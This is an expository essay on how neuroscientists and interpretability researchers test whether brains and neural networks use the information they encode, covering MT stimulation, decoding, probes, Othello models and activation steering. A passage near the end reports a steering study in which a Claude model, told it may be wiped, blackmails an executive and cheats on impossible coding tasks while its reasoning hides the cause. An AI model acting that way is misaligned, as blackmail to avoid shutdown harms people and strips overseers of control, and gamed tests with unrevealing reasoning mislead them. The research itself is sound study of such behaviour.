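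The first step matters most for the question of information. It goes from the axiom that every experience exists for the person who has it to the postulate that the experience's physical basis must have causal power over itself. These are quite different claims, since someone could accept that Alice's experience is hers and explain this by what her brain lets her remember, report and do, without requiring her brain to have power over its own states in IIT's sense. Exclusion involves a similar step. It may be obvious that Alice's visual field has an edge, but it is much less obvious that no smaller or larger group of her neurons could also have an experience, and Kanai and Ma disagree with the theory on this point. They claim that the verdict on simulations depends on exclusion, but not that they have refuted it.

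Evidence from brains could still make IIT as a whole more credible. Supporters of IIT and of global workspace theory agreed on a joint test, with predictions fixed in advance. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a large part in this. IIT's supporters expect the main complex to lie towards the back. Koch had bet Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would identify the neural basis of consciousness by June 2023. Koch recounts in Scientific American that the evidence was partly conflicting by then, and that he gave Chalmers the wine.

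The Cogitate Consortium, which ran the test, published the full results in *Nature* in 2025. It had recorded brain activity in 256 people while they looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols for different lengths of time. Activity at the back of the brain lasted about as long as the picture did, as IIT's supporters had predicted. They had also predicted that areas there would stay synchronised with one another, but the areas didn't. Global workspace theory did no better. Its supporters had expected a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture disappeared, but this was mostly absent, and some features of what people saw left little trace in the prefrontal cortex.

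The failed prediction about synchrony is a problem for IIT because it concerned the connections that are supposed to hold a complex together. But the experiment tested predictions about where and when activity would occur, and nobody calculated φ for any brain. A theorist could locate consciousness at the back of the cortex and still reject the idea that information exists for a system only as causal power over itself.

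## Evidence from brains: readable versus used

Without deciding what consciousness is, experimenters can find out whether an animal uses the information in a group of cells. They need a task in which the animal reports what it perceives, cells whose activity they can record, and a way to change that activity. The best-known experiments that combine all three are about how monkeys see motion.

### Which way the dots are moving

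*Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes experiments in which a monkey keeps its eyes on a central point while dots flicker inside a circle elsewhere on the screen. Some of the dots move together in one of two opposite directions, and the rest jump about at random. After a second or two the dots vanish and two lights come on. The monkey looks at one of the lights to report the direction, and gets a drink if it is right. The monkey's threshold is the percentage of dots that must move together for it to answer correctly on 82% of trials.

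The experiments concerned the middle temporal area, or MT, a patch of visual cortex in which more than 90% of the cells respond selectively to the direction of motion. Cells that respond most strongly to similar directions are grouped in columns.

To see whether single cells carry enough information for the task, Newsome and colleagues recorded from 60 of them in two monkeys. They compared each cell with the monkey by imagining an observer who sees only two spike counts, one from the cell and one from an "antineuron" that is identical but prefers the opposite direction. The observer picks the direction of whichever fired more, so

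P(correct) = P(count for preferred direction > count for opposite direction).

In one session, this imaginary observer had a threshold of 4.4% and the monkey had one of 6.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. For 76% of the cells, the two thresholds were within a factor of two of each other. One cell in MT can therefore carry about as much information about the direction of the dots as the monkey's answers do, but the same might be true of a cell that the monkey never uses.

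The researchers then passed a weak current through an electrode in a column of MT on a random half of the trials. They did this at 62 sites in three monkeys and found a statistically significant effect at 30. At 29 of those 30, the current made the monkey report the stimulated cells' preferred direction more often. In one experiment the current had the same effect as making an extra 7.7% of the dots move in that direction, and in another it had the same effect as an extra 20.1%.

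The direction of the effect matters more than its size, because a current that merely disrupted the monkey's vision would have made its answers less accurate without favouring the direction that the nearby cells preferred. In one case, Newsome and colleagues stimulated two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart whose cells preferred opposite directions, and the monkey's answers shifted in opposite directions. The effect shrank greatly or vanished when the electrode was in a part of MT that served a different part of the visual field from the dots. The current probably didn't just trigger an eye movement, because the positions of the two lights varied across experiments and had no fixed connection to any direction of motion.

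Damage to MT fits the same account. After a small injection of a nerve toxin there, one monkey needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge the direction of motion, but only on the side of the visual field that the damaged tissue served. It could still judge the orientation of faint stationary stripes on that side as well as before.

### Seven conditions

Parker and Newsome (1998), in *Sense and the Single Neuron*, list what researchers should ideally show before they claim that some set of cells plays a critical role in producing a percept:

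1. They have measured the cells' responses and the subject's responses in comparable ways.
2. During the task, the cells respond differently to the stimuli that the subject has to tell apart.
3. These differences are reliable enough to account for the subject's accuracy.
4. When the same stimulus is repeated, chance variations in the cells' firing predict the subject's judgement.
5. Interfering with the cells' firing changes the judgement.
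6. The firing doesn't depend on the kind of movement the subject makes to report what it perceived.
7. Removing some or all of the cells impairs perception, even if only slightly or for a short time.

The robot with two registers shows why the fifth and seventh conditions are needed. Register B is connected to nothing, yet it meets all the others. It even meets the fourth perfectly, because on trials with the food on the left, B's occasional wrong values predict exactly when the robot will go right.

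MT cells meet the fourth condition too, but only weakly. Britten, Newsome and colleagues (1996), in *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons*, measured how well someone could guess the monkey's answer from one cell's firing when the dots were equally ambiguous on every trial. Such guesses would be right about 55% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. It is also unclear whether the cell's firing influences the decision or the decision sends signals back to the cell. Chicharro, Panzeri and Haefner (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent relationships between behavioral choice and sensory neural responses*, allow for both in their model of such correlations.

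### The decoder's dictum

Most research on human brains records activity without intervening on it. In functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a scanner measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, typically more than two millimetres across. Researchers train a classifier on the pattern across many voxels and test whether it can identify what the person was looking at on new trials.

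De Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, point out that the experimenter is the one receiving this information. A separate test is needed to show whether the cortex receives it too. They discuss a 2007 test in which Mark Williams, Sabrina Dang and Nancy Kanwisher scanned people while they sorted shapes into categories. The category could be decoded from early visual cortex whether or not people answered correctly, but from the lateral occipital complex, a later area involved in recognising objects, it could be decoded only when they answered correctly.

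This suggests that people's answers depend on the pattern in the later area. They may still use early visual cortex, because a signal can be necessary for a task even when all the mistakes happen further along. For example, the image on a person's retina presumably carries as much information about the shape's category on wrong trials as on right ones, and the person is still using their eyes. The result shows that a decoder can identify the category correctly on trials where the person gets it wrong.

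Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, attack the more general inference from decoding to representation. They call it the decoder's dictum: if researchers can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. They find the dictum, stated or implied, in much of the leading work in the field, and reconstruct the reasoning behind it roughly like this:

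1. Decoding shows that information is present in the activity.
2. If the brain represents something in a pattern of activity, some process must be able to decode it.
3. A state represents something if it carries information about it in a format the brain can use.
4. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted signals and compares the sum with a cut-off, works much as a neuron downstream might.
5. So if a linear classifier can decode the information, the brain probably represents it.

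Researchers already distrust more powerful, non-linear classifiers, because these can extract information that the brain can't. Ritchie and colleagues argue that linear classifiers are also "informationally greedy", because they use any difference between two conditions, including those that come from how the scanner samples the tissue.

In one fMRI comparison, a classifier identified the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, but with only 65% accuracy from the human counterpart of MT. Yet fewer than half of V1's cells are sensitive to motion, and V1 has no columns for direction. The classifier probably relied on a bias in how V1 responds to different directions across its surface, which is detectable in voxels but has little to do with how the cells encode motion. Anyone who used the classifier's accuracy to locate motion perception would have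 chosen the wrong area.

Decoding can also miss information that is present in the brain. Recordings from single cells show that face areas near the front of the monkey's temporal lobe strongly distinguish individual faces, but a classifier using fMRI data from the same areas failed to tell the faces apart. Even a successful decoder may use a different scheme from the brain's. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation in which researchers decoded numbers stored in binary by using their decimal digits, which worked because the two systems map systematically onto each other.

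Ritchie and colleagues think decoded information is better evidence that the brain uses it if it also predicts behaviour. They think this is still not enough, since a region can hold information that correlates with what the brain uses without being in a form the brain can use. They want a psychological model that links the structure of the activity to behaviour. For example, a classifier draws a boundary between activity patterns for animals and patterns for other objects. The model predicts that people will respond faster to pictures whose patterns lie further from the boundary, and experiments have found this.

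This test is harder to pass by accident than decoding is, but an exact copy of the right activity would still pass it, even with no connection to the person's movements. The remedy therefore deals with bad formats but not with register B.

### Information that reaches the choice

Neuroscientists have also tried to measure directly how much of the information in recorded neural activity affects the animal's behaviour. In *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception*, Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017) look for activity in which information about the stimulus and information about the choice overlap, and call the overlap intersection information. The important evidence comes from error trials, because on correct trials the stimulus and the choice agree, so a cell that follows one also follows the other.

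Suppose a monkey sees dots move left or right on eight trials, while an experimenter records from two cells that each signal "left" or "right":

| Trial | Dots | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Monkey's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | left | left | left |
| 2 | left | left | left | left |
| 3 | left | left | right | left |
| 4 | left | right | left | right |
| 5 | right | right | right | right |
| 6 | right | right | right | right |
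| 7 | right | right | left | right |
| 8 | right | left | right | left |

Each cell is right on six trials out of eight, so if these proportions hold in general, each carries 1 − 0.811 ≈ 0.19 bits about the dots. A decoder would do equally well with either. But cell 1 is wrong only on trials 4 and 8, when the monkey is also wrong, so it always agrees with the monkey's choice and carries a full bit about it. Cell 2 is wrong on trials 3 and 7, when the monkey is right, and right on trials 4 and 8. It therefore agrees with the choice on only four trials of eight and carries no information about it. The intersection information is 0.19 bits for cell 1 and 0 for cell 2.

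Real cells are rarely this tidy, so Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant*, give a general definition. Let S be the stimulus, R the neural response and C the choice. Then

I_II(S; R; C) = min { SI(C : {S; R}), SI(S : {R; C}) }

SI stands for shared information. The first term is the information about the choice that one could get from either the stimulus or the response. The second is the information about the stimulus that one could get from either the response or the choice. A stimulus and a response that are statistically independent can still share information about a choice, so the first term isn't enough by itself. Taking the smaller term ensures that a response with no information about the stimulus scores 0.

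The measure can also be 0 for a cell that carries information about both the stimulus and the choice. Suppose a cell fires faster for rightward motion, while the precise timing of its spikes reflects a habit of looking right, and only the timing affects the choice. An experimenter could then learn about the dots from the cell's firing rate and about the choice from its spike timing, but these are separate pieces of information.

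Pica and colleagues applied the measure to 299 cells in the touch area of rats that were telling textures apart with their whiskers. Spike timing and overall spike rate carried about the same information about the texture, 0.009 and 0.0085 bits per cell, but the intersection information was 0.007 bits for timing and 0.003 for rate. So about 80% of the texture information in the timing was also information about the rat's choice, compared with roughly 30% for the rate. In mice that turned left or right depending on where a sound came from, the share was 24% in auditory cortex and 73% in the posterior parietal cortex, which links the senses to movement. The amounts of information are tiny and the mouse estimates are quite uncertain, but they rank cells and areas in a way that decoding alone can't.

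A positive score still doesn't show that the animal uses the cell, as Pica and colleagues acknowledge. A third cell that was also right 75% of the time, but whose mistakes were unrelated to the monkey's, would agree with the monkey's choice on 62.5% of trials because both tend to follow the dots. The formula would give it a score of about 0.05 bits. The problem is worse for the robot. Both of its registers always match the move, so even the idle register B scores 0.53 bits, the highest possible for that sensor.

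### Switching cells on with light

To find out whether cell 1 affects the choices, an experimenter has to make it signal "left" or "right" regardless of the dots and see whether the choices follow. Panzeri and colleagues propose combining their analysis with such interventions, which are much more precise with optogenetics than with an electrode. Researchers give cells a gene for a light-sensitive protein and can then turn those cells on or off with light, within milliseconds and sometimes one by one.

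In *Cortical layer-specific critical dynamics triggering perception* (2019), Marshel, Kim and colleagues trained mice to distinguish stripes at different angles. When they used patterned light to activate cells that respond most strongly to one angle, the mice responded as they had learned to respond to stripes at that angle. The result resembles the one in MT, but here the researchers had picked the cells individually by what they respond to.

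A more recent experiment used illusory shapes, in which people see an edge where none is drawn. Shin, Ogando and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference*, found cells in V1 of mice that respond to an illusory bar but not to the separate parts of the picture that produce it. Activating these cells with light, with no picture on the screen, recreated V1's usual pattern of activity for the illusory bar. The cells therefore make a difference to their neighbours. The pattern in V1 doesn't show whether a mouse then sees a bar or would act as if it did.

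### Stimulating the face area

The fusiform face area, on the underside of the temporal lobe, responds more strongly to faces than to most other things. Damage in this region, especially on the right side, can leave people unable to recognise familiar faces, though they may still recognise them by their voices. But strokes and injuries don't follow the borders of the area, so it is hard to tell from such cases which damaged tissue caused the problem.

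Stimulation is more specific. In *Electrical Stimulation of Human Fusiform Face-Selective Regions Distorts Face Perception* (2012), Parvizi, Jacques and colleagues passed current through electrodes implanted over face-selective tissue in a patient's right fusiform gyrus. The face of the person in front of him seemed to change into someone else's. Other objects appeared to change much less, and pretending to stimulate had no such effect.

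This is good evidence that activity in the area affects how people see faces, but it doesn't show that the area represents *faces*. Richmond notes in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* that neuroscientists still disagree about whether it represents faces specifically or some broader category. Experiments on monkeys have made the question harder. In *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects*, Moeller, Crapse and colleagues (2017) found that stimulating monkeys' face areas strongly distorted how they perceived faces and didn't affect how they perceived many other objects. But it also changed how they perceived apples, cartoon houses and even some objects that don't normally activate the stimulated area.

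The area may represent something like "roundish thing with features in roughly the right places". Or it may represent faces, and the current may have made the monkeys misperceive apples as slightly face-like. The current would have the same effects in either case.

### What interventions can miss

An electrode excites whatever is near its tip, and the cells it excites then excite others. Newsome and colleagues could check how the preferred direction changed along the electrode's path but not to either side of it, so in some experiments the current almost certainly reached neighbouring columns. Light can target single cells, but their activity spreads too. In the experiment with striped patterns, stimulating enough cells with the same preference activated many more.

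Silencing cells can mislead in a different way. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues found that briefly silencing the motor cortex of rats badly disrupted a movement they had learned, although permanently removing the same tissue largely spared it. The sudden silencing apparently upset other areas that could produce the movement without the motor cortex. Newsome and colleagues recognised a similar problem with the damage in MT. The effect of the damage alone would be compatible with MT supplying only a steady background drive to some other area that contains the real signals about direction. The bias from stimulation makes that explanation much less plausible.

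Negative results are even weaker evidence, because brains often have spare capacity. The monkey with the small injury to MT recovered within a week of daily practice, so someone who tested it only afterward might have concluded that the damaged cells never mattered. When the researchers destroyed MT completely on one side in another monkey, the impairment shrank after the first week but never disappeared, so pathways outside MT must have partly compensated.

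A variant of the robot shows how completely redundancy can hide a contribution. Suppose three registers copy the sensor and the motor follows the majority. If an experimenter overwrites any one register with a coin toss, the robot still succeeds 90% of the time, because the other two registers agree. Testing the registers one at a time would therefore suggest that the robot uses none of them. If the experimenter randomises two at once, they outvote the remaining register on a quarter of trials and success drops to 70%. With all three randomised, it drops to 50%. In a brain, the number of combinations quickly becomes too large to test.

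Even a clear effect on behaviour leaves open what the cells represent. In the dot task, the monkey could give only two answers, and the individual dots always moved in the same direction as the whole pattern. Hedges, Gartshteyn and colleagues (2011), in *Dissociation of Neuronal and Psychophysical Responses to Local and Global Motion*, separated the two kinds of motion with displays in which small patches drifted one way while the whole pattern moved another. Cells in MT responded to the motion of the patches and not to that of the pattern, whereas people who watched similar displays saw the pattern's motion. The stimulated cells in the earlier experiments may therefore have been signalling rightward motion at one location, even though the monkey's answer was about the dots as a whole.

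## Testing whether a neural network uses what it encodes

An experimenter can read every activation in an artificial neural network on every input, set any of them to any value, and run the same input again. Nobody can do this with a monkey's brain. The experimenter can therefore test separately whether a state carries information, whether the network uses that information, and whether the state can be wrong. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding makes these her three criteria for representation in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) and describes an experiment for each. She presents them as conditions that most existing theories of content include in some form, not as a new theory.

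Her main example is an imaginary mistake by BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Suppose researchers train BERT further to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". One of them suggests that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb. To make this testable, Harding divides the network at some layer. The layers up to that point turn the sentence into a list of activations, *h*, and the later layers turn *h* into a verdict. The later layers are therefore the consumer of *h*. By her criteria, *h* represents parts of speech if:

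1. **Information:** across the sentences in the task, *h* carries information about the word's part of speech.
2. **Use:** the network uses this information to do the task.
3. **Misrepresentation:** on a particular sentence, *h* can be wrong about the part of speech.

Harding takes the task as given, so she can leave open where a network's functions come from.

### What a probe can establish

Testing for information takes only a probe, trained on some labelled words and tested on others. The result gives a minimum for the mutual information:

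I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − L

Here Z is the property, H(Z) is the uncertainty about it before looking at *h*, and L is the probe's average loss, a penalty that is largest for confident wrong answers. If nouns and verbs are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that *h* carries at least 0.8 bits of information about Z. A probe's failure is very weak evidence that *h* lacks this information, since a better probe might have succeeded.

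In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much of a probe's success is due to the probe itself, using ELMo, another language model of BERT's generation. They trained probes to sort words into 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they trained probes to predict tags assigned at random to each word in the vocabulary. A word kept its tag wherever it appeared, so "cat" might count as an adverb in every sentence. Nothing in ELMo's training would have led it to encode these tags, so a probe could learn them only by memorising which tag went with which word.

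| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity. The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the small neural network can also learn random answers well, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo. On a second task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the network did slightly better with random answers (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%). Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer but more selective on its second.

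The control has its own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in the random task, so the task rewards pure memorising in a way that real language doesn't. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that probes learned the random tags much less well from an untrained network's activations than from a trained one's. A probe's score on random tags therefore depends partly on the activations, so selectivity doesn't measure the probe alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still presents control tasks as the baseline for probes.

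A perfectly selective probe would still read register B in the robot as easily as register A.

### Removing the information

To test for use, Harding proposes an intervention that she calls "ablate". The experimenter changes *h* so that the later layers can read less about the part of speech, leaves everything else in *h* as it was, and checks whether the output gets worse. The difficulty is that nobody knows how the later layers read *h*. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for them. Let *g* be any successful probe that the later layers might plausibly resemble, which could mean that it is linear and no bigger than it needs to be. A change *a* counts as removing information if, for every such probe,

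H( g(a(h)) ) > H( g(h) )

This means that every part-of-speech probe becomes less certain. Probes for all other properties should give nearly the same answers as before. Researchers can train only a few probes and check only some other properties, so experiments approximate this test to varying degrees.

The output also has to get worse in the way we would expect if the model had lost the information. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If an experimenter removes the information about whether the subject is singular, the split should move towards 50–50. If the model instead switches to "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, it may do worse at predicting the next word, but it still treats the subject as singular. The direction of the effect mattered for the same reason when researchers stimulated motion-sensitive cells in monkeys.

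An early experiment of this kind shows how widely the information a probe can read from a network can differ from the information the network uses. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe to read a property from BERT's activations, then deleted the directions that the probe relied on. They repeated this with a new probe trained on what was left each time, until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT's final layer predicted the right word. As a control, they deleted the same number of randomly chosen directions.

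| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (12 kinds) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

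A probe could tell where phrases start, but deleting this information did not hurt BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses it only in earlier layers. Deleting part-of-speech information did far more damage than deleting random directions. Across the six properties they tested, a probe's accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from deleting the property, though six is a small sample.

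The last row is weaker evidence than it appears. To remove grammatical relations, the procedure had to delete 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting 738 random ones was nearly as destructive. When Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back and retrained the final step, word-prediction accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the deletion must have destroyed other information as well.

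Whether BERT appears to use information about phrase boundaries also depends on whether it can see the word it has to predict. It could in these runs, which is why it scored 94%, but many of the words were hidden during its original training. With the word hidden, BERT scored 57.7%. Deleting the information about where phrases *end* reduced this to 56.2%, a small effect but larger than that of random deletion, which reduced it to 57.3%.

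Harding finds two faults with this method as a version of her test. It deletes only the information that linear probes can read, so a non-linear probe can sometimes still recover the property. It is also more drastic than necessary, because her test requires only that probes become less certain about the property, while this method leaves linear probes no information about it. In the sentence about John, for example, deleting information about the part of speech of "waltzes" might also disrupt information about that of "danced".

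### Changing and correcting it

Harding's "modify" intervention moves every plausible probe's reading towards an answer the experimenter chooses. She calls the intervention "correct" when that answer is true. The activations misrepresent a property if correcting them improves the output in the expected way.

For the sentence about John, the researchers would first look for a layer where probes usually distinguish nouns from verbs but classify "waltzes" as a verb. They would then adjust *h* in small steps until the probes classified it as a noun, penalising any step that changed other probes' outputs for tense, number or the neighbouring words. Then they would run the later layers on the adjusted *h*. If the researcher's explanation is right, BERT will now give a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical. If its output stays the same, this layer's encoding of "waltzes" probably wasn't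 the cause, and the original output may have been due to something else, such as the unusual phrase "danced waltzes across".

A change in whether BERT accepts a sentence wouldn't be conclusive either, because the edit might make BERT more likely to accept any sentence. The researchers could check this by applying the edit to sentences that are ungrammatical for unrelated reasons. They could also try the reverse edit, pushing a noun towards "verb" in a sentence that BERT accepts, which should make BERT reject the sentence.

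A popular alternative is activation patching, an interchange intervention that copies activations from one run into another. Harding argues that it is poorly suited to studying mistakes. Copying activations from a second sentence corrects a mistake only if the network represented that sentence correctly, and the experimenter can't tell from the sentence alone whether it did.

Shauli Ravfogel and others came closer to a modify intervention in 2021. In "The keys that the man holds are rusty", the verb "are" agrees with "keys", not with the nearer noun "man", which is inside the relative clause "that the man holds". They hid the verb and shifted BERT's activations at that position so that probes classified it as inside or outside a relative clause. If BERT uses the clause boundary to find the subject, shifting the activations towards "inside" should cause more agreement errors, and shifting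 them towards "outside" should cause fewer. The results matched this prediction, which Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, treat as confirmation that BERT uses the boundary.

### A network that learned Othello

It is often unclear what a network that processes language should represent. A board game avoids this problem because the rules determine exactly what is on the board after each move. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) therefore trained a small network, of the kind used in language models, on the game of Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the player then turns over the trapped discs. The network was given only lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C5", and no description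 of the board or the rules. Its task was to continue the list with a legal move, not to win.

After the network was trained on 20 million random games, its first choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Li and colleagues showed that it hadn't simply memorised games by removing from the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves. The error rate on the full set of games was still only 0.02%.

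They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares in every layer. A small neural network used as a probe was wrong on 1.7% in the best layer. The same type of probe was wrong on about 26% when the network it read had random weights, so the probe wasn't computing the board by itself.

To test whether the network uses the board state it encodes, Li and colleagues picked a disc and adjusted the activations until the probe classified it as the other colour. They had to repeat this in each later layer, because those layers also draw on information about the old board that the first edit left unchanged. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the *edited* board. Measured against those moves, the predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it.

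Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why linear probes had failed. The network encodes squares as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player who moves next, rather than as black or white. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so no fixed direction in the activations stands for black. When they trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", accuracy rose to 99.6%. They could then flip a disc by adding a single vector to the activations in each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors. Erasing a disc by moving its square towards "empty" left an average of 0.02.

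This is unusually good evidence of use, because the changed moves fit the proposed content in detail. It also led to a correction of that content, from "black" to "mine". Both are true descriptions of a square, but "mine" matches the variable that the network uses and that matters for deciding which moves are legal.

Some smaller networks encode information they don't use, like the robot with its idle register. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes can read the board from even a single-layer Othello network. But according to Millière and Buckner, interventions showed that shallow networks don't use this information to choose moves, while deeper ones do. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama and Mistral, and recovered the board layout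 with up to 99% accuracy using a method that needed no labelled boards. This makes it much more likely that networks generally encode the board, but decoding accuracy can't show what they do with that information.

The full-sized network also seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves. From about the middle of a game, it sometimes identifies all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the first from which probes can read the whole board correctly, and this becomes more common towards the end. With few squares left, a simpler rule may be enough. Yet editing the encoded board late in the game still changed the predicted moves as expected, with only 0.11 errors on average, so the network uses the board even when it might not need it.

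### Desperation in a language model

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, both read and intervened on the activations of a much larger system, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy" and "desperate". They then computed an "emotion vector" for each word by averaging the model's activations over its stories, subtracting the average over all the emotions, and removing the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text.

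To check that the emotion vectors weren't just responding to particular words, researchers used messages in which only a number changed. For example, a user mentions taking Tylenol for back pain, and the dose ranges from safe to dangerous. The activations along the vectors changed with the dose.

An experiment on preferences provides the clearest link between what can be read from a model's activations and what the model uses. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between activities, for every pairing of 64, and used its choices to give each activity a chess-style Elo rating. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. The more strongly an activity activated the "blissful" vector, the higher its rating tended to be (a correlation of 0.71), while for "hostile" the correlation was −0.74. They then added a vector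 to the activations while the model was reading about half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between how well a vector had predicted preferences and how much adding it changed them was 0.85. Changing a state that the model didn't use would have left its preferences the same, even if that state predicted them.

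Adding a vector in this way is called steering. In another test, the model plays an assistant that learns from a company's emails that an executive may be about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. When Sofroniew and colleagues added the "desperate" vector at 5% of the typical size of the activations, the assistant blackmailed the executive in 72% of runs. When they subtracted it, the rate was 0%. Subtracting the "calm" vector led to blackmail in 66% of runs, and adding it reduced the rate to 0%.

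The results were similar for programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Increasing steering along the "desperate" vector from −10% to +10% raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. In one unsteered run, activation along this vector rose as the model's attempts kept failing and fell after a trick solution passed the tests, so the vector was active without steering at about the point where the steering results suggest it would matter. When steering toward desperation made the model cheat, its written reasoning often showed no sign of emotion, so someone who read only the text would have missed the cause.

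The vector may represent "desperation", but "under severe pressure" might fit equally well, since the vector also makes the words "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely. Adding the "sad" vector made blackmail less common, as did adding "happy", so the content is more specific than "something bad". Adding a little anger increased blackmail, but at 10% the assistant angrily told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. Results like these narrow down the content in a way that a single before-and-after comparison can't. Sofroniew and colleagues also stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything.

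### Activations that never occur naturally

Steering and patching can put a network into states that no input would ever produce, and its behaviour in those states may not be a good guide to how it normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose a network's natural activations for some class of inputs, plotted as points on a graph, fill a disc of radius *r*. The activation from one run is at the far right of the disc, and the activation from another is at the very top. If an experimenter combines the horizontal coordinate of the first with the vertical coordinate of the second, the new point is √2 · *r* from the centre, outside the disc. The same problem arises for any shape except a box lined up with the axes. Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods,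 and all three moved activations measurably away from their natural distribution.

Often this does no harm. If the next layer uses only the sum of two activations, raising one by 3 and lowering the other by 3 may create an unnatural pattern, but the rest of the network proceeds exactly as before. In general, when a layer multiplies its input by a matrix *W*, a change *v* makes no difference if *Wv* = 0, because

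W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

In other cases, an unnatural state activates a pathway that is normally silent. Grant and colleagues construct a small circuit with four activations, *h₁* to *h₄*, and three units. Each unit computes a sum and outputs 0 if the sum is negative:

- Unit 1: 0.75*h₁* + 0.25*h₂* + 0.5*h₄* − 0.5
- Unit 2: *h₂* − 0.5
- Unit 3: *h₁* + *h₂* − *h₃* − *h₄*

The circuit assigns an input to class A if the three outputs add up to more than 0, and otherwise to class B. Each class has two natural patterns. To turn B into A, an experimenter might add the difference between the average A pattern and the average B pattern, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

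| Pattern | *h₁*, *h₂*, *h₃*, *h₄* | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, shifted | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, shifted | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The circuit now classifies both shifted patterns as A, but it does so for the first only because of unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. Despite the experiment's apparent success, the experimenter has found a way to control the circuit without finding out how it recognises A.

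Such a pathway can also stay hidden until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the circuit with a third class, C, and a context signal. Normally the circuit never outputs C when the signal is below 1. After the shift, it still classifies the first B pattern as A when the signal is weak, but classifies it as C when the signal is above 0.75. An experimenter who tried only weak signals would think the intervention had no side effects.

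They remedy this by training the intervention to keep edited activations close to natural ones. For each edit, they average the natural activations from inputs that already have the intended values, and penalise the edited activations for their distance from this average. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought edited activations closer to natural ones without making the intervention less accurate. In a simpler artificial task, the penalty reduced one measure of the gap between edited and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and the interventions also worked better on classes they hadn't been fitted to.

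Grant and colleagues emphasise that this only lowers the risk. One reason is that an average of natural states may be a state the network never enters. In their own circuit, the average of the two A patterns is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), for which all three units output 0, so the circuit would put the "typical" A in class B.

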